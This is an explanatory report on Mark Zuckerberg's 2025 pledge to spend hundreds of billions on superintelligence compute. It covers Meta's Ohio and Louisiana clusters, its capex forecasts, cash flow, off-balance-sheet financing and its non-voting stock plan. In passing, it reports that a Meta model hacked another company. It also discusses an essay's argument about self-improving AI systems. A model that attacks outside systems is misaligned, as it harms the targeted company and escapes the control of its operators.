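# Mark Zuckerberg's plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power for superintelligence

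## What did Zuckerberg say Meta would build, and how much of it exists?

Meta Platforms owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and earns nearly all of its money from advertising. In July 2025 its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power for superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human ability across most intellectual work. He said Meta's existing business could pay for it. Since then Meta has built an AI computing site in Ohio that is one of the largest in the world, started a bigger one in Louisiana and released a new family of AI models. By December 2026 its spending had exceeded the cash coming in, and it had begun to sell stock to pay for AI.

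"Compute" means the chips and data centers that train and run AI models. The industry measures its largest sites in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear power plant. Some figures count only the power for the computing equipment ("IT power"), while others count the whole site, including cooling. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers using satellite images and permits, puts whole-site power 20–50% above IT power, so a site can reach a gigawatt by one measure but not the other.

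Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. Meta's figure also includes principal payments on finance leases. Guidance is a company's published forecast of its own revenue, costs or capex. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capex.

### The pledge of July 2025

Zuckerberg announced the plan on 14 July 2025 on Threads, Meta's social network. The software developer Manton Reece (2025) quoted the opening the same day, in which Zuckerberg promised to invest "hundreds of billions of dollars into compute" and wrote, "We have the capital from our business to do this." Reece commented that Meta was the last company he wanted to have this power, because businesses that depend on advertising "will always be misaligned with human needs."

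The post named two clusters, which are large groups of chips wired together to work on the same job. Prometheus was to come online in 2026 with more than 1 GW. Hyperion would grow to 5 GW "over several years", and more "titan" clusters would follow. Zuckerberg also cited a report by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that Meta was on track to be the first AI lab with a cluster of over 1 GW. Carroll, the editor of the trade publication Converge Digest, noted that Zuckerberg also wanted Meta to lead in computing power per researcher.

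Zuckerberg made that last boast while Meta was reorganizing its AI work. Llama 4, released in April, had disappointed developers, and Reuters (2025) reported that the reorganization followed "setbacks" with the model and the departure of key staff. In June Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Wang took charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which brought the company's AI work together. Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, joined to lead its products and applied research. Meta was recruiting researchers with pay packages worth many millions of dollars and with access to chips. Fortune (2025) reported that the new team would have "unparalleled compute". The Threads post was partly meant to attract researchers, which is a reason not to read its numbers as a budget.

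The July pledge gave no total and no deadline. At a White House dinner on 4 September 2025, President Trump asked Zuckerberg how much Meta would spend in the United States, and he answered "something like" at least $600 billion through 2028. A live microphone later picked him up telling Trump that he hadn't been sure which number the president wanted. But the figure was more than a slip, because Meta repeated it in a company statement in November. It also covers different spending from the July pledge. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said it includes the company's US operations and hiring as well as its data centers. It therefore can't serve as a forecast of capital spending, still less of spending on AI chips.

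### What the computing power is for

Two weeks after the Threads post, Zuckerberg (2025) published a public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, that set Meta apart from labs that, as he saw it, wanted to direct superintelligence centrally and automate people's work. He said Meta would give each person their own AI, which would know their goals and help them reach them. He expected the rest of the decade to be "the decisive period" for which of the two visions won, and wrote that Meta had "the resources and the expertise to build the massive infrastructure required."

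Zuckerberg also wrote in the letter that Meta would have to be careful about which models it open-sourced, meaning published for anyone to download and adapt. Meta had been known for doing this with Llama. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, took this as a sign of retreat from open source.

Zuckerberg published a much longer essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, on 10 August 2026. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, noted that it appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company. Zuckerberg kept the personal agent but changed other parts of the plan. Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". Its board would approve the safety criteria for new models and review whether each release met them. On paper this is a real limit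 on his authority, though his shares carry the votes that elect the board. He proposed that frontier labs give the government unfinished versions of their models during training, so that it could repair weak points in critical systems before the models were released. He also committed Meta to free versions for billions of people, with an auction to set the price for those who want more compute.

Zuckerberg also gave a new reason for the spending. Any lab that doesn't give a substantial share of its compute to AI systems that improve themselves will fall behind, he wrote, so all of them will do it. But a system that works on its own efficiency might get 100 times more intelligence from each gigawatt, and a small fraction of the world's compute could then outweigh the rest. He argued that people must therefore direct the large majority of the world's compute toward their own goals. That would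 require Meta, the other labs and the cloud companies to build enough for both those goals and self-improvement.

The 100-fold figure weakens the case for the remedy. If 1% of the world's compute becomes 100 times as efficient, it roughly matches the other 99%, and doubling everyone's data centers doesn't change that ratio. Balance returns only if the efficiency gains also reach the machines that serve ordinary users, which depends on what the labs share and how fast. The argument does change how much compute Meta could say it needs. In 2025 that was enough to build superintelligence and deliver it to Meta's users. In 2026 it became enough to outweigh whatever the self-improving systems are using, an amount with no obvious limit.

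The essay's argument about alignment looks weaker still. Zuckerberg defines alignment as an agent sharing its user's goals, and reasons that people won't give sensitive tasks to agents they distrust. He concludes that if billions of people come to use and scrutinize such agents, the labs "will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". Wide use would show that people find the agents worth having, but people have adopted plenty of products at that scale without being able to tell what the products were optimized for.

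### Prometheus

On 19 October 2026, the Meta engineers Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026) announced in *Inside Prometheus* that the first phase of Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, was complete. Two years earlier, the site had handled ordinary web traffic. It now held hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for AI, in several buildings connected by miles of fiber to work as a single machine. Meta plans to reach about 1 million GPUs.

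Meta has already used the first phase of the cluster as intended, to train the Muse models. They include Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg called "our first frontier model" in Meta's third-quarter results (Meta, 2026). His description implies that the earlier Llama models were not at the frontier. Meta Superintelligence Labs had released its first model by April, according to Meta's first-quarter results (Meta, 2026), but it did not have one that Zuckerberg would call a frontier model until about 16 months after the unit was founded. Lee and colleagues report that Muse Wonder achieves state-of-the-art performance on agentic tasks, in which a model carries out work over many steps.

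Large training clusters are hard to run because one faulty server can stall an entire job. During the Muse Wonder runs, an interruption came about once every 47,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would halt about every 28 minutes. Even so, more than 85% of the computing time in the main training phase went into useful work. Fixes since then have lengthened the interval to more than 54,000 GPU-hours.

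Prometheus may not be a gigawatt cluster yet. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* traces the site building by building, and the table below uses its estimates. The last column adds Epoch's general allowance of 20–50% for cooling and other overhead.

| Date | Change at the site | IT power (MW) | Implied whole-site power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | First buildings running | 76 | 91–114 |
| January 2026 | Buildings 1–6 running | 368 | 442–552 |
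| August 2026 | Four tents added | 471 | 565–707 |
| End of November 2026 (projected) | Eight more tents, two gas plants complete | 676 | 811–1,014 |
| July 2027 (projected) | Three more buildings, from the developer Vantage | 868 | 1,042–1,302 |
| Third quarter of 2028 (projected) | Last six tents | 1,022 | 1,226–1,533 |

To save time, Meta put much of its hardware in weatherproof fabric tents, next to rented space and conventional data center halls. Electricity then became the bottleneck. At the end of August, twelve tents in the north of the site looked finished but stood idle because the gas plants meant to power them weren't ready. Six of them may stay idle until 2028, when a third plant is due.

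Epoch's database already lists 676 MW as the site's current capacity, but that figure is based on documents that gave late 2026 as the date for the two gas plants. The latest direct evidence is infrared drone video from 31 August, which showed four of the six southern tents giving off heat, and footage from 8 September, which showed the northern plant's turbines in place but not yet running. So 471 MW is the better-supported figure for current capacity, and 676 MW is the likely one for December. Prometheus did come online in 2026, as Zuckerberg promised, but it almost certainly does not have a gigawatt of IT power, and it reaches a gigawatt for the whole site only at the very top of the range.

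Meta was not the first to reach a gigawatt of IT power. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, the Memphis site of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, as the largest AI data center at 946 MW. By 6 November, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, also from Epoch, listed the New Carlisle site that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses as the largest. At 1,037 MW, it was the first in the ranking to pass a gigawatt. Epoch's database has since put Colossus 2 back on top at 1,246 MW, with Meta's Prometheus fourth.

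Epoch AI expects about one in five of these estimates to miss the true value by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order of the top two could easily be wrong. Such errors are less likely to explain Meta's place behind them. Measuring whole-site power doesn't support the claim either, because Colossus 2 would have passed a gigawatt by August, when Prometheus had at most about 700 MW. However, Epoch lists Prometheus among the sites that have at some point held the record for computing capacity.

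### Hyperion and the clusters after it

Hyperion, in Richland Parish in northeastern Louisiana, is not running any AI yet. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, updated on 27 November 2026, lists its current IT power as zero. Satellite images from September show three complete buildings with their cooling almost fully installed, and six more at various stages of construction.

The timetable here also depends on the power supply. The utility Entergy expects two gas plants beside the campus to be ready by the end of 2028 and another nearby in 2029. Based on those dates, Epoch projects 1,117 MW of IT power at the end of 2028 and 2,064 MW a year later. These projections are uncertain: three weeks earlier, Epoch's ranking had shown 1,632 MW for 2028. Still, the current projection is consistent with Meta's early plan. ETCentric's *Meta Power Play Includes Data Centers of Up to 5 Gigawatts* relayed a spokesperson's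 statement in July 2025 that Meta planned to reach 2 GW by 2030 and grow from there.

The 5 GW are much further off than "several years" suggests. In July 2026 Meta raised its commitment to the campus from $10 billion to more than $50 billion, and Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* specifies 5 GW of IT capacity, the stricter measure. 李's *Meta再砸400亿美元，加码路易斯安那州数据中心*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives 2036 as the expected completion date. Meta has agreed to pay for the construction of ten Entergy power facilities. Zuckerberg wrote in his 2026 essay that building power generation wherever Meta invests keeps local electricity prices low, but consumer groups in Louisiana fear that the new plants will raise them.

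For its other "titan" clusters, Meta has announced campuses of about 1 GW each in El Paso, Texas, and Lebanon, Indiana, which would bring its gigawatt sites to four. Quartz (2026) reported that by May 2026 Zuckerberg was talking about building "tens of" gigawatts.

The $50 billion figure for Hyperion probably leaves out most of the chips. Epoch estimates the cost of the first 2,064 MW alone at $78.2 billion, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the full 5 GW campus would cost around $190 billion.

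## How much is Meta spending?

Meta forecasts capital expenditures of $135–145 billion for 2026, about twice the $72.2 billion it spent in 2025. Each time it has updated a year's forecast since the start of 2025, it has raised at least the low end of the range.

| Date | Year covered | Capex forecast ($ billion) | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2025 | 60–65 | 62.5 |
| April 2025 | 2025 | 64–72 | 68 |
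| 30 July 2025 | 2025 | 66–72 | 69 |
| 29 October 2025 | 2025 | 70–72 | 71 |
| January 2026 | 2025 | 72.2 (actual) | – |
| January 2026 | 2026 | 115–135 | 125 |
| 29 April 2026 | 2026 | 125–145 | 135 |
| 29 July 2026 | 2026 | 130–145 | 137.5 |
| 21 October 2026 | 2026 | 135–145 | 140 |

In its second-quarter results, Meta (2026) forecast total expenses of $165–169 billion for 2026, a range that some secondary reports mistakenly give as the capex forecast. Total expenses are the costs of running the company for a year, such as salaries, electricity and rented cloud capacity. They include capex only through depreciation, the accounting charge that spreads the price of a server or a building over the years it is in use, so adding the two forecasts together would count some of the same equipment twice. The expense forecast has since risen to $175–179 billion, according to *Meta Platforms Inc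 Earnings*, a summary of the October earnings call by the market research company AlphaSense. The rise of about $10 billion matches a legal settlement that Meta booked in the third quarter.

### Why the forecast keeps rising

In July 2025, Meta raised the bottom of its capex range slightly, by $2 billion, Reuters reported in *Meta shares jump as AI fuels ad sales, outweighing big capital costs*. In October, Meta (2025) said its compute needs had "continued to expand meaningfully", even compared with its expectations three months earlier, and warned that capex would grow by a notably larger dollar amount in 2026 than in 2025. Li said in Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) that the company was also trying to secure the capacity it might need in 2027 and 2028.

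On the same call, Zuckerberg argued for building early. He said some people expect superintelligence within a few years and others in five or seven years or longer, and he wanted Meta to be ready for the earliest dates. If superintelligence took longer, Meta would use the spare machines to improve its feeds and advertising. In the worst case, it would slow construction while it grew into what it had already built, and take "some loss and depreciation". The size of that loss depends on how much of Meta's spending has gone to chips by then, because they lose value as faster ones come out, while an empty data center keeps much of its value for years. Li said Meta was preparing sites so that it could add capacity quickly later, which limits the risk as long as it buys the chips late.

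The April 2026 rise had a different main cause. Meta attributed it to higher component prices and, "to a lesser extent", to data centers for later years. In *Meta (Trans)*, its notes on the earnings call, Dolphin Research (2026) singled out memory chips. If prices were the larger factor, more than half of the extra $10 billion bought no additional computing power. Fortune (2026) reported that Li also told analysts "we have continued to underestimate our compute needs". Her explanation fits the longer record better, because Meta was already raising its forecasts in 2025, citing demand.

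The top of the 2026 range has stayed at $145 billion since April. The July and October changes therefore mean that Meta is now surer of spending the money, but they don't show that it plans to spend more than it allowed for in April.

Meta has given no capex figure for 2027. Bleeker (2026) reports in *Meta's CFO Says "Our Expectation Is That Compute Will Be Even More Central"* that when an analyst asked in April, Zuckerberg and Li hinted at further growth but gave no number. Meta still had not given a figure in July, when Dolphin Research (2026), in *META (Minutes)*, described the company as racing to build capacity over the next two years. AlphaSense reported that in October Meta was still working on its 2027 budget and promised guidance with its fourth-quarter results.

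Meta spent $85.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026. To reach the bottom of its range for the year, it would have to spend $49 billion in the fourth quarter, 41% more than in the third. Reaching the top would take $59 billion. A year of spending at those quarterly rates would come to roughly $197–237 billion.

The other way to estimate Meta's 2027 spending starts from the industry total. Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, cited Melissa Otto of S&P Global, who expected spending on tech infrastructure to reach $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. The midpoint of Meta's 2026 forecast is about 18% of that year's total, and the same share in 2027 would be about $213 billion. Both methods suggest roughly $200 billion or more, though Meta could still miss its own range this year or slow down next year.

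### Capex against revenue and cash

Meta's revenue is growing quickly for a company of its size, but its capex is growing much faster. The table compares the first three quarters of each year, in billions of dollars.

| Quarter | Capex | Revenue | Capex as share of revenue | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 13.7 | 42.3 | 32% | 10.3 |
| Q1 2026 | 19.8 | 56.3 | 35% | 12.4 |
| Q2 2025 | 17.0 | 47.5 | 36% | 8.5 |
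| Q2 2026 | 31.1 | 60.8 | 51% | 0.8 |
| Q3 2025 | 19.4 | 51.2 | 38% | 10.6 |
| Q3 2026 | 34.9 | 64.6 | 54% | −2.1 |

Meta's capex jumped in the second quarter of 2026. By the third quarter, it was 54% of revenue, up from 38% a year earlier. The figures in Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) imply that third-quarter cash from operations rose 9% from a year earlier, from $30.0 billion to $32.8 billion. Capex rose 80%, so free cash flow fell from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion.

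A 2025 US law delayed Meta's shift to negative free cash flow by sharply reducing its federal tax payments. The company paid $2.0 billion in income taxes in the first half of 2026, down from $5.5 billion a year earlier. Its free cash flow in the second quarter of 2026 was only $784 million, and would probably have been negative without the lower tax payments. Free cash flow also leaves out some regular bills. In that same quarter, Meta paid $1.4 billion in dividends and $4.3 billion in taxes on shares it gives to employees.

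In July 2025, Zuckerberg claimed that Meta's business could supply the capital. That was narrowly true for the first nine months of 2026, when cash from operations exceeded capex by about $11 billion, but the fourth quarter will probably use up that surplus. Meta forecasts fourth-quarter revenue of $73–76 billion. If cash from operations grows in line with revenue, it will be $37–39 billion for the quarter. Free cash flow for the whole year would then be close to zero if capex is at the bottom of the range, and about negative $10 billion if it is at the top.

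### The settlement and the fall in profit

Meta's operating profit fell 37% in the third quarter of 2026, to $13.0 billion from $20.5 billion a year earlier. The fall came from a $9.9 billion charge for an August settlement with US state attorneys general over social media and teenagers' mental health, not from AI spending. Without that charge, operating profit would have risen 11% to $22.9 billion. The 11% overstates the growth, because legal charges also lowered the 2025 figure, by an amount Meta did not give.

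The cost of AI shows up in Meta's profit margin. Operating profit fell from 40% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025 to 20% a year later. The settlement accounts for about 15 of those 20 percentage points, and the other five come from costs that grew faster than sales. Excluding the settlement, costs rose 36% while revenue rose 26%, and operating profit was $22.9 billion. At a 40% margin, it would have been about $3 billion higher.

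Much of that $3 billion is probably AI spending, but not all of it is. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Li said costs were rising because of pay for technical staff, especially AI researchers, as well as depreciation, data center operations, rented cloud capacity, legal costs and "third-party AI token costs". The token costs are fees for using other companies' AI models, which Meta still pays for while it builds its own.

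The settlement explains little of the fall in free cash flow. Gerut reported that Meta will pay the states about $18 billion over the next decade, depending on cooperation from TikTok and YouTube, so Meta probably hasn't paid most of the money yet. More legal costs may follow. On the day of the results, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in penalties over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, but Meta plans to appeal.

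Capex has reduced Meta's cash flow far more than its profit because depreciation lags behind spending. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta spent $31.1 billion on capex but recorded only $6.4 billion in depreciation and amortization (a similar charge for assets such as patents). The book value of its property and equipment rose from $121 billion at the end of 2024 to $226 billion in June 2026. Most of that $226 billion will reduce profits in later years, even if Meta stops building.

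### How close Meta is to "hundreds of billions"

Meta's capital expenditures since the pledge total about $127 billion, still short of $200 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" could mean. The quarterly amounts, starting with the third quarter of 2025, are $19.4 billion, $22.1 billion, $19.8 billion, $31.1 billion and $34.9 billion.

If Meta meets its forecast for the fourth quarter, the total will be $177–187 billion at the end of 2026. It would then pass $200 billion in the first quarter of 2027 unless spending dropped well below its recent level. Counting from January 2025 instead, the total is $158 billion by September 2026 and would be $207–217 billion by the end of the year.

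### What capex does not measure

Capex overstates Meta's spending on superintelligence in one respect, because it also covers the machines behind Facebook, Instagram and their advertising, which brought in almost 98% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Li said in October 2025 that capex would grow in 2026 for Meta Superintelligence Labs, AI in the core business and non-AI uses. She said the lab's needs were growing the most but did not give a breakdown.

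These uses also increasingly overlap. Meta now runs every public Reels and feed post on Instagram through a large language model, which labels the post's topic and tone so that the recommendation system can match it to users. In July 2026 Zuckerberg said a significant portion of Meta's compute would go toward training models, growing the core business, and delivering personal agents and other new products, but he again didn't say how much each would get. Meta can also move capacity between them, so a split published in one quarter might not be accurate in the next.

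Capex understates the effort in other respects. It leaves out computing power that Meta rents from cloud companies, which counts as an expense. Some of those rental contracts run for years. It also leaves out researchers' pay, which falls under research and development expenses. Those expenses reached $21.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 67% more than a year earlier. The stake in Scale AI isn't in capex either, because Meta records such purchases as equity investments.

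Meta can also receive equipment before it counts the spending as capex. It counts a finance lease, which accountants treat much like a purchase, only as it repays the principal. It counts other equipment only when it pays the bill. In the first half of 2026, the value of Meta's property and equipment rose by about $12 billion more than cash purchases and depreciation can explain, probably because it had leased some equipment or not yet paid for it. If so, part of the capex it reports later will be for equipment it already has.

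Capex is also much larger than the cost of a training run, the months of computing that produce a single model. A run takes only a small part of its machines' working life, and afterwards they can be used for other work. Meta doesn't publish what its training runs cost.

A three-month training run on the entire Prometheus site would cost roughly $0.9 billion before electricity and staff, less than 3% of what Meta spent on capex in the third quarter alone. This assumes that Prometheus cost as much per gigawatt as Epoch AI estimates for Hyperion, about $38 billion. At that rate, the 471 MW it had in August 2026 would have cost about $18 billion, and if the equipment lasts five years, a three-month run uses up a twentieth of its life. The figure could be too high, since buildings last longer than five years and a run may not need the whole site. But developing a model also takes many smaller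 experiments and failed attempts, which could cost more than the final run.

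## Where does the money come from?

Advertising still supplies most of the money. Since October 2025, Meta has sold bonds and brought in partners to own its data centers, and a year later it began selling stock. It has also saved cash by stopping share buybacks. *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta spent $26.3 billion on its own shares in 2025 but bought none in the four quarters to September 2026.

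### The Hyperion joint venture

Meta (2025) announced on 21 October that it had formed a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm that lends and invests mainly outside the public markets. The venture owns the Hyperion campus in Louisiana and will rent it to Meta. Meta contributed the land and the unfinished buildings and kept 20% of the venture. The Blue Owl funds contributed about $7 billion in cash and took the other 80%. The venture then paid Meta about $3 billion.

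Meta and Blue Owl's funds agreed to share the development cost of about $27 billion in proportion to their ownership, which comes to $21.6 billion for the funds and $5.4 billion for Meta. Global Finance's *The New Power Of Private Credit* gives slightly higher figures of $23 billion and $5.76 billion, which have the same 80/20 split but add up to about $28.8 billion.

This money pays for buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, but not for chips. S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* puts the financed campus at 2.064 GW, while Meta now plans 5 GW. Epoch AI expects those first 2.064 GW to cost $78.2 billion, and the venture covers only about a third of that. The venture's share is also less risky, because Meta has to fund the chips, which age quickly.

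Blue Owl raised its share mainly by borrowing, through a company called Beignet Investor that exists only for this deal. In October 2025 Beignet sold $27.3 billion of bonds that pay 6.581% a year and mature in May 2049. That was 2.25 percentage points more than comparable US government bonds paid. PIMCO, one of the world's largest bond managers, led the buyers. S&P rated the bonds A+, one notch below Meta's own rating.

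Interest on the full amount is about $1.8 billion a year. The bonds exceed Blue Owl's share of the development cost by $4–6 billion, part of which probably covers interest in the years before Meta starts paying rent. After that, the bondholders depend on Meta, because it is leasing the entire campus.

Meta's leases begin when construction is complete and last only four years, with options to extend, while the campus's debt runs until 2049. If Meta moved out in 2033, for example, the venture would have to find another tenant for a two-gigawatt data center in rural Louisiana.

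To protect the investors against this, Meta gave the venture a residual value guarantee, a tenant's promise to make up the difference if a leased asset is worth less than an agreed sum when the lease ends. The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations. If Meta ends a lease or declines to renew it, and certain other conditions are met, it must make a capped cash payment based on the campus's value at the time.

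Suppose, using invented numbers, that Meta leaves when the guaranteed value is $20 billion and the campus is worth $12 billion. Meta would owe the $8 billion difference. If its payment were capped at $6 billion, the investors would lose the other $2 billion. If the campus were worth $22 billion, Meta would owe nothing.

The guarantee would probably cost Meta the most in the same circumstances that would make it want to leave Hyperion. If demand for AI computing collapsed, Meta and other companies would have spare capacity, and the campus would lose value. Zuckerberg's worst case, in which Meta slows construction and takes some losses, could then also include a payment of several billion dollars under the guarantee.

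If the campus opens in 2029 and each extension lasts four years, like the first lease, Meta's guarantee would run until the fourth lease ends in 2045. A fifth lease would end in 2049, when the bonds mature. On those assumptions, either Meta's rent or its guarantee would back the bonds for nearly the whole life of the debt.

### Why the debt is not on Meta's balance sheet

US accounting rules require a company to consolidate a venture like this one, which means including its debts in the company's own accounts, if the company both controls the activities that matter most to the venture's results and could bear significant losses or receive significant gains from it. Meta concluded that it did not have to consolidate. Its guarantee and 20% stake could clearly cost it a lot, so it almost certainly concluded that it does not control those activities.

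Meta's case that it doesn't control the venture is arguable. Blue Owl's funds own 80% of it, and a manager working for the owners doesn't necessarily control what it manages. But Meta manages both the construction and the property, and it is the only tenant. Whether Meta stays is probably the most important decision about the campus.

The short leases keep a second liability small. A tenant records the rent it owes over the term of a lease and counts an extension only if it is reasonably certain to use it. A 20-year lease would have put most of two decades' rent on Meta's balance sheet at the start. With four-year leases, Meta can record a fraction of that, even though it plans to fill the campus with tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips and is unlikely to leave soon after.

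*Hyperion irony* (2026), a column in the capital-markets magazine IFR, argues that keeping the debt off Meta's balance sheet "sits uneasily" with the risk that the bond buyers believed they were taking. If the buyers saw the bonds as a bet on Meta's credit, that is a reason to treat them as Meta's debt. Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the treatment in an unqualified opinion but listed it as a critical audit matter, meaning an issue that required especially difficult judgment from the auditor. The column calls this "a bright red flag", which is too strong, because such matters are common in the audits of large companies and EY did approve the accounts. The listing does confirm that the right treatment was not obvious.

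In its announcement, Meta justified the structure by saying that the short leases give it "long-term strategic flexibility", and described the guarantee as a cost-efficient way to balance that. Meta does have this flexibility, but it may have to pay to use it.

IFR reported that the rating agencies Moody's and S&P disagreed about leases of this kind. S&P's opinion in October 2025 had helped Meta keep the cost of Hyperion off its books. According to Moody's, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle doubled their combined lease commitments to $969 billion in 2025, and more than two-thirds of that was not yet on their balance sheets. Moody's warned that investors might not be fully aware of the companies' exposure.

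The omission of the Beignet bonds from Meta's debt is large but not alarming. *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow* (Almazora, 2026) gives the company's long-term debt as $80.9 billion at the end of September 2026. Adding the bonds would raise that by a third, to about $108 billion.

### Bonds and the El Paso venture

Meta also borrowed in its own name. On 30 October 2025, nine days after the Hyperion announcement, it was seeking at least $25 billion from a bond sale, according to Dunya News' *Meta seeks at least $25 billion from bond offering, Bloomberg reports*. It offered the bonds in six parts, maturing in 5 to 40 years. Unlike the Beignet bonds, these appear on Meta's balance sheet, and Meta must repay them whatever happens to any one data center.

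In 2026 Meta formed another data center venture, with the asset manager BlackRock, for its campus in El Paso, Texas. That campus is about 1 GW, half the size of the one the Hyperion venture is financing.

At the end of September 2026, Meta still held $82.5 billion in cash and securities, slightly more than its long-term debt. It was under pressure to raise money because of the future spending it had already agreed to.

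### The turn to selling stock

Meta's future spending commitments total about $825 billion, Almazora wrote, citing Reuters. That is more than three times the revenue Meta expects for 2026. The company doesn't owe the money today, and much of it will presumably show up in later years as capex or rent, so adding it to forecasts of either would count that part twice. But commitments are harder to cut than plans, so the more of its future spending Meta has under contract, the less it could save by slowing down if superintelligence took longer than Zuckerberg hopes.

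In May 2026, Meta's management gave the board forecasts in which the company would need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, starting as early as that fall, in addition to the cash from its own business. Meta explained this need in an information statement, a document that tells shareholders about a decision they will not get to vote on. *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026) goes through the filing in detail.

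According to Gerut's account of the filing, Meta decided in late 2025 that it needed outside capital, only months after Zuckerberg had said its business could supply the money. By May it expected to need as much from outsiders as he had said the business could provide. Zuckerberg's claim was reasonable for what Meta was spending at the time, but wrong for the plan as a whole, which grew much faster than the cash coming in. Meta still says in the filing that it has enough capital "for its current needs". Its forecasts may be somewhat high, since it wrote the filing to justify a contested change to its shares, but it has acted on them.

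On 26 October 2026, five days after reporting negative free cash flow for the third quarter, Meta announced that it would sell up to $95 billion of stock.

| Part of the plan | Planned size | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Class A common stock, one vote per share | $22.5 billion | Investors bought $25 billion at $625 a share; Meta gets the cash by November 2027 |
| Mandatory convertible preferred stock | $12.5 billion | Investors bought $12.5 billion |
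| Class C stock, no votes | Up to $60 billion | On hold until a trial in April 2027 |

Investors ordered about five times as much Class A stock as Meta offered, according to 金融界's *Meta(META.US)250亿美元股票发行获约5倍超额认购 拟总计筹资980亿美元加码AI* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial site. The larger sale brought the total Meta planned to raise to about $98 billion.

Meta used forward sales, so it did not receive the $25 billion straight away. Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs agreed to place 40 million shares with investors, and could borrow existing shares to do so. According to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026), Meta will deliver new shares by 19 November 2027 at the latest and expects about $24.9 billion in return. The arrangement protects Meta if its share price falls before it needs the money, which fits the filing's statement that current needs are covered.

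The preferred stock generally pays a dividend for a few years and then turns into common stock on a set date. Meta divided it into 250 million depositary shares. *Meta Upsizes Class A Stock Offering To $25 Bln* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported a final size of $12.5 billion, which works out to $50 per depositary share. The preferred stock was the only part of the plan set up to bring in cash immediately, and it would pay for about a third of Meta's third-quarter capex.

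Three of Meta's suppliers, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, had reportedly expressed interest in buying up to a combined $5 billion of the Class A stock. A chipmaker that buys its customer's shares is helping to pay for its own sales, so its investment is weaker evidence of confidence than an ordinary fund's would be. Even the full $5 billion, a fifth of the Class A sale, would hardly matter to Meta's finances because it would cover only about two weeks of capital spending.

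The Meta board committee that negotiated the new shares was also worried about timing and wanted to raise money "before competitors saturate various funding options", according to Rijo. It named Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI as competitors. Alphabet alone had sold $84.75 billion of equity in June.

### Class C stock and Zuckerberg's control

The largest part of the plan depends on a kind of share that doesn't exist yet. Zuckerberg holds about 13.4% of Meta but 60.6% of the votes, because most of his shares are Class B, which carry ten votes each. Whenever Meta issues Class A stock, his portion of the votes shrinks. Rijo reported that Zuckerberg told the board committee he would not support a significant equity financing that reduced his voting power. His refusal was close to a veto, because he can elect every director by himself.

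After eight months and 33 meetings, the committee and Zuckerberg settled on Class C stock, which has no votes. Under the plan in Meta's information statement, *Schedule 14C* (2026), Meta would create the new class on 19 January 2027 and give every shareholder one Class C share for each share they owned. Meta could then sell more Class C shares, or use them to pay employees and buy companies, without changing anyone's voting power. Companies that hold Zuckerberg's shares approved the change in writing with 56.1% of the vote, and no other shareholders voted.

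Zuckerberg's voting majority was not in danger from a sale of this size. Gerut reported that Meta could have raised about $700 billion in ordinary equity before he lost it, and a calculation from the filing gives a similar figure. The 315.8 million Class B shares that approved the plan carry 3.16 billion votes. If that is 56.1% of the total, there are about 5.63 billion votes, of which Zuckerberg controls 3.41 billion. Meta would have to issue 1.19 billion new one-vote shares, bringing the total to 6.82 billion votes, before his share fell to 50%. At $625 each, those shares would raise about $746 billion.

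By the same arithmetic, selling the $98 billion as Class A stock would have lowered his share of the votes from 60.6% to about 59%. Raising $300 billion that way would have left him with about 56%. So Meta could have funded several years of AI spending by selling voting stock, and Zuckerberg would still have had control. The new class mainly protects his margin over the longer term, when further stock sales, employee grants and his own share sales would add up.

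Zuckerberg's own stock sales were a large part of the negotiation. He has pledged Meta stock to his philanthropy, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, and Californians were due to vote in November 2026 on Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth. Class B shares turn into ordinary Class A shares when he sells them, so he normally loses votes when he sells stock to raise cash, but he would keep those votes if he sold Class C shares instead.

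*Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) describes how the terms changed. In August, Zuckerberg asked for 20 Class C shares for every existing share, plus a pay package. That would have put about 95% of the value of his holding into non-voting stock. Without limits on selling that stock, he could have sold nearly all of it and kept his votes. The committee called the request "excessive". According to Gerut, its members discussed resigning at one point.

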